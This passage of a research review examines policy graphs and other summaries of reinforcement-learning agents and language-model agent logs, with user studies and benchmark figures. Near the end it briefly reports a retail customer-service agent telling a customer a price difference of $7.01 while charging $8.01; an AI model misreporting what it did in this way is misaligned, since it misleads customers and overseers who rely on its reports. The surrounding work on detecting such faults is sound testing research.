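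An "or" in a label can be a useful warning that a node mixes different situations. In Mountain Car, where an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, the CAPS graph shows the agent alternating among its three actions at the bottom of the valley. McCalmone and colleagues attribute this to a random policy that builds momentum. We can't tell from the graph alone whether the policy is random or the agent is responding consistently to small differences in speed within the node.

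CAPS records how random the agent's policy is in each state, and highlights as "critical" the tenth of the nodes where the agent's choices are least random on average. The traffic light example from Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues shows a weakness of this rule. Going up on red would be a serious mistake, but on red the agent chooses at random among three safe actions, so red doesn't look critical.

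### Intention-aware policy graphs

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues ask a person to say in advance what the agent might be trying to do, so that important behaviour counts even when it is rare. They call this hypothesis a *desire*. It consists of a set of states and an action that the person expects in them, such as delivering soup when the agent is holding soup and facing the serving counter. "Desire" and "intention" describe an observer's guess about behaviour, which the recordings can support or undermine.

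The same person chooses the predicates that form the nodes. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues recommend predicates that people can understand, can express the desires, and produce few enough nodes for new observations to match recorded ones. They also recommend defining a distance between descriptions, usually the number of predicates that differ, which can help when a description has few recordings. The person draws the graph, checks its scores and revises the predicates or desires if the results aren't good enough.

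The *intention* I_d(s) is the probability, calculated by following the graph's arrows from node s, that the agent will fulfil desire d. An observer attributes the intention to the agent only if this probability reaches a *commitment threshold*, C. If P(s) is the share of time that the agent spends in node s, the scores are

$$\text{interpretability} = \sum_{s:\,I_d(s)\ge C} P(s)$$

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\sum_{s:\,I_d(s)\ge C} I_d(s)\,P(s)}{\sum_{s:\,I_d(s)\ge C} P(s)}$$

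Interpretability is the share of time for which the graph offers an explanation, and reliability is the average probability that the agent does what the explanation predicts. Suppose a mower spends 20% of its time in a node where its intention to dock is 0.9, 30% where it is 0.6 and 50% where it is 0.1. With the threshold C at 0.5, interpretability is 50% and reliability is 72%. Raising C to 0.8 lowers interpretability to 20% but raises reliability to 90%, while lowering C to 0.05 gives 100% and 41%.

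Both scores use probabilities computed from chains of arrows, so the graph's errors carry over to them. In the corridor with one node per cell, the graph puts the agent's probability of reaching the ball from cell 1 at 1/4. But the agent always reaches it on the outward journey and never on the way back, and no commitment threshold can recover that distinction.

### What extra predicates bought in Overcooked

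Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues tested their method in Overcooked, a game in which two agents cook and deliver onion soup in a shared kitchen. They built each graph from 1,500 episodes of up to 400 steps. The smallest set of predicates described what the agent was holding, the state of the pots and the next move towards each item. Three larger sets added what the partner was holding, where the partner was, or both.

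The table shows the results for an agent trained to work with a partner that imitates people. In the Simple layout, the two share a cramped room. In Random 0, a counter separates them and they must pass items across it. The last column is the surrogate's reward minus the agent's. The agent's reward was about 251 in Simple and 108 in Random 0.

| Layout | Added predicates | Action entropy | Next-state entropy | Change in reward |
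|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Simple | None | 1.46 | 0.52 | −61.0 |
| Simple | Item the partner holds | 1.41 | 0.74 | −34.7 |
| Simple | Partner's position | 1.38 | 0.72 | −25.3 |
| Simple | Both | 1.31 | 0.90 | −7.4 |
| Random 0 | None | 1.70 | 0.48 | −108.0 |
| Random 0 | Item the partner holds | 1.57 | 0.68 | −108.0 |
| Random 0 | Partner's position | 1.65 | 0.79 | +0.6 |
| Random 0 | Both | 1.49 | 0.91 | +8.6 |

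In Simple, adding more predicates lowered action entropy and brought the surrogate close to the original agent, but made the next node harder to predict. In Random 0, adding the partner's item lowered action entropy more than adding the partner's position did. Yet the surrogate earned nothing until the position was included, and then it matched the original agent. As in the traffic-light problem, a distinction that lowers average entropy only slightly can determine all of the trained agent's reward.

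The surrogate with both predicates earned more reward than the original agent. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues are suspicious of such results, because a surrogate that outperforms the agent may represent a different policy.

An agent that chose among six actions completely at random provided a check. Its true action entropy is log₂ 6 = 2.585 bits, however finely the states are grouped. In Simple, its measured entropy fell from 2.57 bits with the fewest predicates to 2.54 with the most. That fall must come from having fewer recordings per node, which makes random variation look like a pattern. The fall of 0.15 bits for the agent in the table is much larger, so most of it is probably real.

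The intention scores were best for an agent in Random 0 that had trained from scratch with its partner. With the smallest set of predicates and C = 0.5, it had an attributed intention 77% of the time (interpretability) and a 91% chance of fulfilling it (reliability). In Simple, the agents that specialised in delivering soup had an attributed intention only about 15% of the time. The random agent also had high reliability, but only in states where it spent less than 0.1% of its time, so reliability means little unless interpretability is reported too.

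The intention scores did not always match the reward gap. For the human-trained agent in Random 0, the scores differed little between the four sets of predicates, even though two of the surrogates lost all their reward. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues suggest plotting interpretability against reliability for every threshold, which shows the whole trade-off. A user can raise interpretability just by adding more desires to check, so comparisons are fair only when the list of desires stays the same.

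Stretches of a run with no attributed intention can show what is missing. In one run, the human-trained agent had no apparent intention for about 80 steps. Both pots held soup, and the agent was waiting for a plate that its partner hadn't passed. Later, the agent got stuck while holding soup with an onion on the counter in front of it, a situation that was not in the graph.

### From a kitchen to recorded driving

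*Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs* (Montese, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to 830 recorded drives from nuScenes, a collection of scenes about twenty seconds long. It describes the car's situation with eleven features, including speed, position in the lane, and whether pedestrians or stop signs are ahead. The listed values allow 122,880 combinations. At 40 frames per scene, the recordings contain only about 33,000 frames, so most combinations can't appear in them.

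They tried several sets of features and chose one that scored well on their own measures while keeping the number of nodes manageable. This is a sensible way to design a graph, but the winning set's scores will tend to be optimistic unless new drives confirm them.

The list of desires included unsafe ones, such as failing to brake at medium or high speed with pedestrians ahead. Scoring such behaviour separately keeps it from being hidden in an average over ordinary driving. But the maps in nuScenes don't record the colour of traffic lights, so Montese and colleagues had to assume every light was red when checking whether the car stopped. A car that correctly drives through a green light would then appear not to fulfil the desire, and no choice of coarseness could correct that.

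### Replacing the policy with simple local rules

A summary can be made finer without adding nodes if each node can contain more than one action. *Explainable RL Policies by Distilling to Locally-Specialized Linear Policies* (Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé, 2025) divides the states into regions and gives each region a linear rule, which is a sum of the features with fixed weights, plus a constant. This is a form of *distillation*, training a simpler model to imitate a network. The result has no transition arrows, so it describes what the agent does in each region but not where it goes next.

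The method keeps a list of points and assigns each state to the nearest one, so the regions form a *Voronoi partition*. It starts with a single region and trains the rules on the agent's recorded actions. At intervals, it replays a run and places a new point at a state where the average error of a region's rule has become too large, provided the state is far enough from the region's existing point. It also merges neighbouring regions whose rules have nearly the same weights.

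On Mountain Car, the best set of rules had 32 regions. The average return over 40 repetitions of the distillation was 93.5, the same as the network's. The results were worse on SimpleGoal, where the agent must cross a square to reach a corner while avoiding a pit in the middle. The network averaged 16.6 points and the local rules averaged 12.7, over 85 repetitions with 1,000 runs each. About 13% of the runs were outliers, with an average return of −8.0. One set of rules with 13 regions followed the network's general route but failed to avoid the pit from several nearby states.

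A larger action error need not cost more reward. A slightly wrong direction hardly matters in open space but can be disastrous beside the pit. Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé (2026), in *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models*, therefore use the agent's *critic*, the network that estimated action values during its training. The newer method works as follows:

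1. Assign each recorded state to the nearest point, and fit each region's linear rule to the agent's actions.
2. In each region, select the states that lie more than a minimum distance from its point.
3. Use the critic to estimate the value of the local rule's action in those states, and keep the states with the lowest estimates.
4. Cluster those states with K-means and make the cluster centres into new points. A measure of how compact and well separated the clusters are determines their number.
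5. Repeat, with limits on how many points each round can add.

A state can have a low estimate even when the rule made no mistake. In SimpleGoal, part of the reward is for progress, so little reward remains just short of the goal. Suppose a state there has a value of 11 whether the agent or the local rule chooses the action, while in a state beside the pit, the agent's action has a value of 15 and the rule's action 12. The method would select the state near the goal first, although the mistake is beside the pit. Ranking states by the difference between the two actions' values would put the state beside the pit first.

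Deproost and colleagues compared the critic's guidance with random placement over 20 runs per task. Lunar Lander is the spacecraft task described earlier, and in BipedalWalker the agent controls a two-legged robot.

| Task | Network's return | Return with critic | Return with random placement | Regions with critic | Regions with random placement |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SimpleGoal | 15.2 | 13.5 | 13.4 | 3.6 | 6.4 |
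| Mountain Car | 93.7 | 90.8 | 91.9 | 5.8 | 14.4 |
| Lunar Lander | 161.8 | 154.8 | 160.8 | 55.9 | 152.0 |
| BipedalWalker | 313.0 | 226.0 | 195.1 | 116.7 | 363.8 |

With the critic, the method used about a third to a little over half as many regions as random placement. Its return was close to that of random placement on the first three tasks and clearly higher on BipedalWalker, though still well below the network's. These figures don't isolate the critic's contribution, because the number of regions changed along with how they were placed. For example, random placement might have done just as well on Lunar Lander if it had stopped at 56 regions.

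The minimum distance also strongly affects the number of regions. On SimpleGoal, a distance of 0.3 produced nine regions and 0.6 produced three. Deproost and colleagues tuned this and the other settings by hand to balance return against size.

The choice of units affects which differences the regions can show. One set of Mountain Car rules had a minimum distance of 0.3, but the car's speed ranges only from −0.07 to 0.07. Two states at the same position can therefore never be far enough apart for speed alone to create a new region. The local rule has to account for speed instead. For example, the region around position −0.573 sets the force to

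$$F = -1.846x + 39.945v - 1.567$$

where x is the position and v is the speed. At the region's centre, the rule pushes left when the car is still and right once its speed to the right exceeds about 0.013. A policy graph that shows one action per node would need at least two nodes for this. The set has only three regions, but someone has to work through the formulas to understand them.

That becomes impractical with many features. The two-legged robot has 24 features and four motors, so each region's rule contains 100 numbers, and the rules for 117 regions contain about 11,700. Deproost and colleagues also acknowledge that the borders are hard to interpret, because each depends on the positions of the neighbouring points. Counting regions therefore makes these models look much simpler than they are.

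### Where extra groups stop helping

When Terra and colleagues increased the number of levels per predicate from two to three, the average F1 score rose from 59.1 to 70.4, about 70% of the total improvement from adding levels. The score peaked at 75.1 with five levels, stayed there at six and fell to 74.3 at seven.

Accuracy fell from 78.5% with three levels to 76.8% with four, then rose to its peak with five. The drop may have occurred because the boundaries for four levels don't include all the boundaries for three, so the finer description can lose a useful one, as K-means did in the corridor. Despite the lower accuracy, the rules earned their highest average reward with four levels when they controlled the environments.

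Other curves flatten at very different sizes, with a few regions enough for Mountain Car and dozens needed for Lunar Lander. On BipedalWalker, 364 randomly placed regions earned less reward than 117 placed with the critic, so adding regions in the wrong places can be worse than having fewer. In Overcooked, the surrogate for the agent trained from scratch in Random 0 lost about 5% of the reward with the fewest predicates, 3% with the partner's position included, and 5% with the most predicates. The partner's behaviour may have mattered less to this agent's choices.

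All of these methods need a number set by hand to find a best size. CAPS needs α, the Voronoi methods need a minimum distance, and intention-aware graphs need a commitment threshold as well as a choice of predicates. Topin and Veloso's ε, Bewley and colleagues' penalty per group, and the weight β in Abel's rate-distortion method play the same role in earlier work. The Voronoi method's clustering does choose how many new points to propose, but it bases that choice on how well the states separate, not on how well the rules predict the agent.

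Each extra node adds to the reader's effort, while better prediction is measured in bits, reward or wrong guesses, and the recordings don't determine how to trade one against the other. Some comparisons don't require that trade-off, since 117 regions with a return of 226 are better on both counts than 364 with a return of 195. But ruling out the options that are worse on both counts still leaves a range of sizes to choose from.

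Another way to avoid setting a weight for readability is to test each graph size on new runs and keep the one that predicts best. However, this selects as much detail as the recordings can support, which usually increases with the number of runs and can exceed what a person can read.

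## Tests with people

Recordings of an agent can show how much of its behaviour a policy graph preserves, but not whether people can use the graph. To test this, several research groups have given people such summaries and asked them to name a node, predict an action or decide how to improve a robot.

### Finding the car in the graph

McCalmone and colleagues tested CAPS, which groups states with a decision tree, on the Mountain Car task. They recruited 120 online workers and showed them a still frame of the car with either one of three policy graphs or no graph. They first asked which node matched the frame, then revealed the correct node and asked what the agent would probably do next. Workers earned a bonus for each correct answer.

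| Graph | Answers | Correct node | Correct action | Both correct | Both correct, 20 longest responses |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 33 | – | 3% | – | – |
| Topin and Veloso | 39 | 3% | 28% | 3% | 5% |
| Zahavy and colleagues | 45 | 42% | 47% | 16% | 10% |
| CAPS | 46 | 78% | 87% | 70% | 80% |

The paper's abstract reports 80% for CAPS against 10% for the next best graph, counting only the 20 responses per graph that took the longest. Over all responses, CAPS still has a large lead, at 70% against 16%. McCalmone and colleagues say that workers who took longer generally did better, but with Zahavy and colleagues' graph the slowest workers got both answers right less often.

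The result without a graph is surprisingly low, since random guessing among the car's three actions would be right about a third of the time. Workers probably assumed that the car should drive straight towards the flag without first rocking back and forth. McCalmone and colleagues chose the task because the agent's actions can be counter-intuitive. The study therefore tested whether a graph could correct a mistaken expectation using only three frames.

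This test doesn't show whether CAPS groups states better than the other two methods, because the graphs also differed in their labels. CAPS labelled its nodes in words, such as "At the bottom", while Zahavy and colleagues' graph had pictures and Topin and Veloso's had neither. Without labels, finding the right node is close to guesswork, and only one of 39 answers with Topin and Veloso's graph was correct. Using the same kind of label on all three graphs would have separated the effect of the grouping from the effect of the labels.

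Labels should matter less for the second question, since everyone knew the correct node by then. Among workers who had first picked the wrong node, 8 of 10 with CAPS then named the right action, compared with 14 of 26 with Zahavy and colleagues' graph and 10 of 38 with Topin and Veloso's. This may be because CAPS formed nodes with more consistent actions, or because it shows the actions and their probabilities on the arrows, which may be easier to read.

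McCalmone and colleagues also showed people CAPS graphs of different sizes. The size that CAPS selects automatically gave the best combination of comprehension and low action entropy. Once people had found the right node, about 90% or more named the right action, so most of the difficulty was in matching a situation to a node. This matching is probably harder in most other tasks, because Mountain Car has only two features, position and speed.

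### Sixty runs as a graph or as video

Bauer and colleagues asked 18 people to decide which extra demonstrations would most improve a robot. The robot had attempted three tasks (setting a table, preparing a tray and cooking), and participants studied 60 runs of each. They used a behavior graph for one of the first two tasks and a video browser for the other. The browser played six runs at a time and could filter them by success or failure. For the third task, participants could choose either tool, and 16 of the 18 chose the graph.

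The table gives average ratings on a scale from 0 to 100, adjusted for task, order and experience. The last row is in percentage points.

| Measure | Graph | Video | Difference | 95% credible interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Perceived temporal demand | 38.7 | 64.8 | −26.1 | −38.4 to −14.0 |
| Effort | 38.1 | 61.0 | −22.9 | −37.7 to −7.8 |
| Confidence in the decision | 61.3 | 58.8 | +2.5 | −9.8 to +15.5 |
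| Regret | 7.9 | 7.0 | +0.9 | −6.1 to +8.5 |

The graph lowered perceived temporal demand (how hurried people felt) by 40.3% and effort by 37.6%. The temporal demand ratings don't establish that people finished sooner.

*Regret* measures the quality of the decision. Before the study, Bauer and colleagues had collected 30 extra demonstrations for every option, retrained the robot on each set, and measured how often it then succeeded. Regret is the success rate of the best option minus that of the option the participant chose:

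$$\text{regret} = SR_{\max} - SR_{\text{chosen}}$$

If the options lead to success rates of 70%, 60% and 45%, someone who picks the second has a regret of 10 percentage points. Measuring regret is a stronger test than asking people whether they understood, because the score depends on the robot's later performance.

Regret is less informative when the options hardly differ. For cooking, no option made a significant difference, so regret there may largely reflect chance. With 60 test runs, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 6.5 points, so two equally good options could easily appear that far apart.

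Eighteen people are enough to establish a strong preference. If each had chosen at random, 16 or more would pick the graph in only about one study in 1,500. The reductions in perceived demand and effort are also too large to dismiss as chance. But the sample is too small to show that decisions were equally good with the graph and with video. Bauer and colleagues conclude that the graph loses negligible information for this purpose, but the interval for regret includes a result 8.5 points worse for the graph, which would be more than double the regret with video.

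Clicking on a node in the graph plays the recordings behind it, so the study is better evidence for using merged states as an index to recordings than for relying on the graph alone. The graph's advantage might grow with thousands of runs, because nobody could watch them all.

### How people judge similarity

To use a summary in a new situation, a reader has to decide which of the summarised situations it resembles. *Summarizing agent strategies* (Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne, 2019) argues that people are likely to represent states differently from the agent. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues, 2019) tested how people extend a summary to states they have not seen. Its summaries showed the agent's actions in selected example states rather than a policy graph, but readers of either kind face a similar problem.

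They considered two ways a reader might reason. One is to copy the agent's action from similar examples, and the other is to infer the agent's goal and work out how to reach it. They modelled the first with a method that favours the same action in states with a high similarity, v. For a single new state s and two possible actions, coded 0 and 1, the prediction reduces to a weighted average of the actions a_i in the examples s_i:

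$$\hat a(s) = \frac{\sum_i v(s, s_i)\,a_i}{\sum_i v(s, s_i)}$$

The model predicts action 1 if the result is above one half. Suppose a summary shows two patients, and the agent prescribes a drug (action 1) to the first but not the second. A reader who compares the absolute levels in a blood test judges a new patient's similarity to be 0.8 to the first and 0.2 to the second. The result is 0.8, so this reader expects the drug. Another reader, who compares the shapes of the bar charts, might judge the similarities to be 0.3 and 0.7. From the same examples and by the same reasoning, that reader gets 0.3 and expects no drug.

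Lage and colleagues recruited 147 online participants. Each saw one summary of an agent's behaviour in one of two tasks, then predicted the agent's action in nine new states. The summary was designed for either similarity or goal reasoning. In one task, the agent treated simulated HIV patients, and the summary showed 12 patient states as charts of six biomarkers. In the other, the agent moved around a grid of coloured tiles, and the summary showed 24 states.

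| Task | Summary for similarity reasoning | Summary for goal reasoning | Random guessing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| HIV treatment | 45% | 33% | 25% |
| Coloured grid | 38% | 37% | 20% |

In the HIV task, 78% of participants said they judged by similarity, and only one described inferring a goal. The summary that suited their reasoning improved accuracy by 12 points. On the grid, 27% described goals, 15% described similarity, and the rest gave answers too vague to classify. The type of summary made no significant difference there. Participants who reasoned about goals were right 66% of the time, compared with 27% for those who used similarity. But these groups had only 20 and 11 people, and participants chose their own approach, so those who understood the task better may have been more likely to think about goals.

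People also did worse than the models predicted. On the same nine HIV states, a simulated reader using similarity got 67% right with the summary designed for it and 33% with the other summary. People got 45% right with the better summary. The participants' descriptions suggest why. Some compared the absolute heights of the bars, and others compared the overall shape of the chart. On the grid, some thought the agent was heading for the centre of the screen, although the instructions said it responded only to colour.

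These comments show that people's sense of similarity can differ from the method's. Lage and colleagues suggest that this difference lowered accuracy, but they didn't test it separately, since the two summaries were designed for different kinds of reasoning and didn't differ in which features counted as similar. People's own sense of similarity may sometimes help. On the grid, people did better than a simulated reader whose reasoning didn't match the summary. The simulated reader got only 11% or 22% right.

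A summary can have high action fidelity and still be hard for people to understand, as the HIV simulations show. For the goal-reasoning model, Lage and colleagues used K-means to merge the states into 100 groups, and the most common action in each group was correct more than 95% of the time. The participants never saw these groups. They might have predicted better with them, but they would still have had to decide which of the 100 groups a new patient belonged to.

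Later work also finds differences between readers. *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator* (2025) is about people who must decide when to take over from an agent, and reports significant differences in how users understood a driving agent's policy. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Policy Summarization* (2025) criticises earlier methods of selecting important states for ignoring what the reader already believes. If readers differ this much, one similarity measure may not suit them all, even for the same agent.

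### Policy graphs against other formats

Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2022), in *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, compared two ways of presenting the same merged states. Their policy graph for three search-and-rescue robots had 63 nodes and 577 arrows, and they considered graphs with hundreds of nodes and arrows too complex for people. So they extracted the most probable path through the graph and showed it either as a chart of completed tasks or as an animation. On average, the 116 participants answered 1.8 out of 2 questions correctly with the chart and 0.9 with the animation. Participants rated the chart as more complete, but their other ratings didn't differ significantly.

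The result favours the chart over the animation, but the comparison wasn't a test of the merging, which was the same for both. Both formats also show only the most probable path, which may be uncommon. In the three-robot example, the path had eight nodes. If each of its seven moves had a probability of 80%, the probability of the whole path would be 0.8⁷, or about 21%.

Boggess and colleagues made a more direct comparison in later work on robots that each follow their own policy. They showed 20 people either Hasse diagrams, which give the order of tasks for the whole team, or a separate CAPS-style policy graph for each robot. On average, participants answered 4.25 of six questions correctly with the diagrams and 3.1 with the policy graphs. The diagrams came with a table of who did what and a list of ordering rules, which may account for some of the improvement. Participants again rated the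 two formats similarly, though they rated the diagrams slightly higher for completeness.

Boggess and colleagues warn that separate graphs can mislead because each highlights one robot's most likely sequence. Suppose a team has three plans:

| Share of runs | Robot 1 | Robot 2 |
|---:|---|---|
| 40% | Puts out the fire | Clears rubble |
| 30% | Clears rubble | Puts out the fire |
| 30% | Clears rubble | Checks the stairs |

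Clearing rubble is the most common task for both robot 1 (60%) and robot 2 (40%). Both graphs would highlight rubble, although the robots never clear it in the same run. Each graph is correct, but a reader who combines them will imagine a plan the team never follows.

In a second study, 21 people answered questions using written explanations based on either the diagrams or the separate graphs. They did significantly better with the diagram-based text, which included "must" and "may" conditions. But the scenario had only four robots and four tasks, so the result may not extend to the much longer warehouse explanations.

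Language models can also write summaries. In *From Actions to Words*, Admoni, Hallak and colleagues (2026) converted an agent's trajectories into text and had GPT-4 Turbo, which is much weaker than current models, summarise them. They compared these summaries with videos of selected moments, not with policy graphs. Of 192 participants, 75.5% preferred the text, but when participants had to match a summary to one of three videos of different agents, accuracy did not differ significantly between the two formats. Bauer and colleagues' robot study also found a clear preference without evidence of better judgement.

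### Testing for hidden behaviour

A reader can do well in most of these tests without noticing what a merge has hidden. For the first question in the CAPS study, the correct node was the one to which CAPS had assigned the frame, so the question tested whether people agreed with the grouping, not whether the grouping was sensible. The action question could expose a misleading node only if one of the three frames showed the hidden behaviour. In the 2022 study by Boggess and colleagues, the chart and the animation omitted the same alternative paths, so comparing them couldn't reveal the omission.

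Bauer and colleagues came closer with the table-setting task. The robot's training data lacked one position of a milk carton, and only demonstrations with the carton in that position improved its performance. A graph that merged all the carton positions could have hidden the problem, but graph users and video users made similar choices. However, participants had two advantages that someone looking for a rare fault would not have. This was the robot's most frequent failure, and they could see from the list of options that the carton's position might matter.

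Amitai, Amir and Avni (2025) tested the search for faults more directly in *ASQ-IT*, though without a policy graph. Their system lets people request clips by describing how a clip starts, how it ends and what happens in between. In Frogger, for example, the agent sometimes jumped backwards for no apparent reason, and a user could ask for every clip in which it did so with a clear road ahead. People with some knowledge of AI did better at a debugging task with this system than with a fixed selection of clips. They also used it to form and reject their own explanations of the agent's behaviour. But they had to build requests from predicates an expert had chosen in advance, so a fault that no predicate describes could still be hard to find.

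A similar experiment could test merging itself. Researchers could draw two graphs of a mower that occasionally drives through a flowerbed, one with a separate node for the flowerbed and one that merges the flowerbed with ordinary lawn. They could then ask people who don't know about the fault whether they would let the mower into their garden. None of these studies made this comparison.

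## Logs of deployed language-model agents

A language-model agent works by writing text and calling software tools, and it leaves a log of steps. Each step typically contains written reasoning, a tool call such as a search or a file edit, and the text that the tool returned. Unlike a mower's position (a pair of numbers) or an Atari frame (a grid of pixels), text has no fixed coordinates for a similarity measure to start from, so anyone who wants to summarise the log must first decide what makes two steps alike.

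Suppose an agent is checking a website's code for security holes and takes these three steps:

| Step | Tool call | Result |
|---:|---|---|
| 1 | Search login.php for "escape" | Nothing found |
| 2 | Search payment.php for "escape" | Three matches |
| 3 | Read login.php | Sixty lines of code |

Steps 1 and 2 use the same tool, steps 1 and 3 concern the same file, and steps 2 and 3 both returned output. Each pair is similar by one of these reasonable measures and different by the other two.

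A step also leaves out the earlier conversation, which the model usually takes into account when choosing its next move, so it may have good reason to respond differently to two identical steps. Action fidelity is a poor test here because the tool call is part of the step, so a node usually contains the agent's action already. Researchers instead measure how well the graph predicts the next step or the outcome of the run. Most of their measurements come from agents attempting benchmark tasks rather than working for customers.

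### One node per kind of action

*Automata from Agent Traces* uses the simplest measure, which ignores nearly all the text. It gives each step a short label, usually the name of the tool, and treats the most recent label as the agent's state. In the log "user, search, edit, search, execute", both searches become one node, with one arrow to "edit" and another to "execute". As in a Moore machine, each node has one action. There is always one node per label, plus one for the start, which gave 7 to 43 nodes on twelve public datasets.

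These small graphs predict the next label fairly well. Across five datasets, the average uncertainty about the next label was 2.44 bits given only how common each label was. Also knowing the current label reduced it to 0.93 bits. Since n bits of uncertainty corresponds to 2ⁿ equally likely possibilities, this is a drop from about 5.4 possibilities to 1.9.

Finer states gave worse predictions. RPNI, an older algorithm for learning automata, produced between 382 and 59,510 states on the same datasets, and its predictions averaged 3.40 bits, worse than predictions that ignored the state. Most of its states had too few recorded visits to estimate frequencies reliably, a problem that Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues warned about. RPNI is a weak comparison, though, because it needs examples of invalid sequences and the logs contain none.

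Giving the model a longer memory helped more than making the states finer. Also using the last seven labels lowered the average from 0.93 to 0.73 bits, and from 1.07 to 0.69 for SWE-agent, an agent that repairs software. So the Markov assumption discards useful information about these agents, even though the one-step graph is a good start.

The graphs also reproduce new runs almost perfectly. *Replay fitness*, the share of a run's steps that follow existing arrows, was at least 0.997 on every dataset. But replay fitness alone predicted failure no better than chance, because failed runs follow the same arrows as successful ones. Predictors did much better when they used a measure of how unusual the run's moves were, together with details about each node, such as how often the agent visited it, how long its messages were and how often errors occurred. Merging by label discards information such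 as message length and errors. The predictors' AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one, reached 0.941 for a telecom support agent and 0.799 for SWE-agent.

The paper's monitor for stopping SWE-agent's failing runs early had an F1 score of 0.904, but flagging every run would have scored 0.914, because 84.3% of the runs failed. The paper also builds a single graph from four language models' customer-service runs. This graph replays each model's runs perfectly, which the paper presents as evidence that tools and instructions shape behaviour more than the model does. But that result is almost guaranteed, because the graph already contains every model's transitions. Graphs built separately for each model share 80–92% of their transitions, which is better evidence for the claim.

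The method also deletes any arrow that occurs only once in the log, unless it is the node's only exit. This removes harmless digressions, but it would also remove the arrow from a routine search to deleting a customer's files if a coding agent made that move only once.

### The same command in different phases

A coding agent may run a test script to reproduce a bug before editing any code, then run it again to check the repair. A graph with one node per command merges the two runs. *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) separates them by phase of work. Its graph, called Graphectory, has a node for each distinct action with its exact arguments, and assigns the nodes to three phases: finding the fault, patching it and validating the patch.

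Two of the researchers and GPT-5 independently labelled the commands with the phases they could belong to. Where the three disagreed, the two researchers settled the label together. Rules then choose a phase for commands that have several possible ones. For example, running a test counts as finding the fault if the agent has not yet patched anything, and as validation if it has. The similarity measure therefore depends on the agent's history, much as it did with the mirrored coordinates in the maze of Zahavy and colleagues.

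The researchers agreed on what each command can be used for, but their agreement is weaker evidence that the rules assign the right phase in a particular run. An agent might patch one file, realise that the fault lies elsewhere and run a script to look for it. The rule would count that script as validation, so a reader would think the agent was checking its work when it had gone back to looking for the fault.

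Liu and colleagues applied the method to 4,000 runs by two software agents, SWE-agent and OpenHands, each with four language models. Failed runs had larger graphs, with more returns to earlier nodes. Successful runs often went from finding the fault to patching it to validating the patch, but a run could succeed without a sound process. On one issue, one version of SWE-agent edited a file line by line and repeated a failed edit twice, while another edited it once and submitted the patch without running any tests. Both solved the issue, so merging runs by outcome would have hidden the difference.

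*Graphectory Viewer* (Jyu, Liu and Jabbarvand, 2026) turned this method into an interactive tool. The 3,973 non-empty runs average 35,664 lines of log, and their graphs average about 35 nodes. Nearly all of that reduction comes from drawing each action as one node and showing its text only when the user clicks on it. Merging repeated actions shrank the graphs by only 14.7% on average, because steps merge only if their commands match exactly, and few do.

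Even so, the strict measure sometimes merges steps with different purposes. In one example, the agent runs the same command before and after patching the code, so both runs share a node. The viewer gives that node two colours and a tab for each step so that readers can tell the steps apart.

Five people tried the viewer and a command-line log reader on five search tasks each. They got 21 of 25 answers right with the viewer and 2 of 25 with the log reader. However, everyone used the log reader first, and the tasks, such as finding a run with a command repeated at least twenty times, suited a visual search. The result shows that people can find things quickly in such a graph, but not whether they understand the agent better.

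### Labels written by a language model

Rules about patches and tests don't apply to an agent that books flights, so some researchers ask a language model to invent the categories. In *ATLAS* (2026), a model sorts each step by what the agent did and by what the result meant, and an algorithm merges the resulting sequences into a Markov chain.

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents*, use a similar method on customer-service agents whose internal workings they cannot see. A language model reads all the recorded conversations, writes a list of activities and assigns one to each of the agent's replies. "What is your reservation code?" and "Could you give me the booking reference?" then belong to the same node of a graph, and its arrows show what the user did next. One graph for an airline agent had 46 activities and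 54 transitions.

Lin and colleagues use the graph to suggest tests. Each test repeats a conversation up to a node and then changes something, for instance by asking for a refund before the agent has looked up the order. Limited to 50 per agent, these tests covered an average of 38.8 to 46.0 distinct checks that an agent should make. Tests written from the same conversations without a graph covered fewer in all four domains, but the gap ranged from 9.6 for the airline agent to 0.6 for the telecom agent. The telecom gap is far smaller than the variation between repetitions.

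This is evidence that the groups are useful, but it doesn't show that the labels are right. Lin and colleagues chose agents with policy documents clear enough to check the mined graphs by hand. But their only figure for agreement with a human expert, an overlap of 0.94 on 26 airline tests, is for a different model, which judged what the tests covered. It does not measure how often the model that grouped the replies put two different ones in the same node.

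The nodes also describe only what the agent says. One of the tests detected a retail agent telling a customer that a price difference was $7.01 while charging $8.01. A node labelled "confirm completion" could contain this reply along with honest ones. If a tool changed a refund without reporting it and the agent's reply stayed the same, no grouping of the conversation could reveal the change.

### The same log grouped by activity and by subject

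*Taxi*, a November 2026 technical report by Rival Research, a security company's research group, has the clearest comparison of two similarity measures on one log. Four language models from 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1) examined the same 2,737 warnings from a program that scans code for security flaws. For each warning, the agent could read files and run searches for up to 20 steps before deciding whether the flaw was real. According to the benchmark's labels, 89% of the warnings were false alarms. The log contains 10,515 runs and 87,140 steps.

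One grouping separated steps by tool, then used text patterns to divide them by what the agent was doing, such as tracing data, looking for protections or recovering from an error, and by the reasons given for a verdict. This produced 29 groups. The other grouping also separated steps by tool, but then clustered their text embeddings with K-means, which produced 36 groups. These reflected what the code was about, such as database queries, web forms or container settings. *Taxi* notes that long passages of code can dominate a step's text, which may be why the embedding groups reflected the code's subject more than the agent's activity.

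The activity groups showed differences in working style. Gemini 3 Pro often alternated between locating code and reading code other than the flagged lines. Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to follow one attempt at error recovery with another. Claude and DeepSeek usually consulted a list of vulnerability patterns just before giving a verdict, which the Gemini models rarely did. This view would be useful to someone trying to improve the agents' tools. But like the Atari graphs, the eight-group drawing leaves out rare moves, here those with a probability below 0.15.

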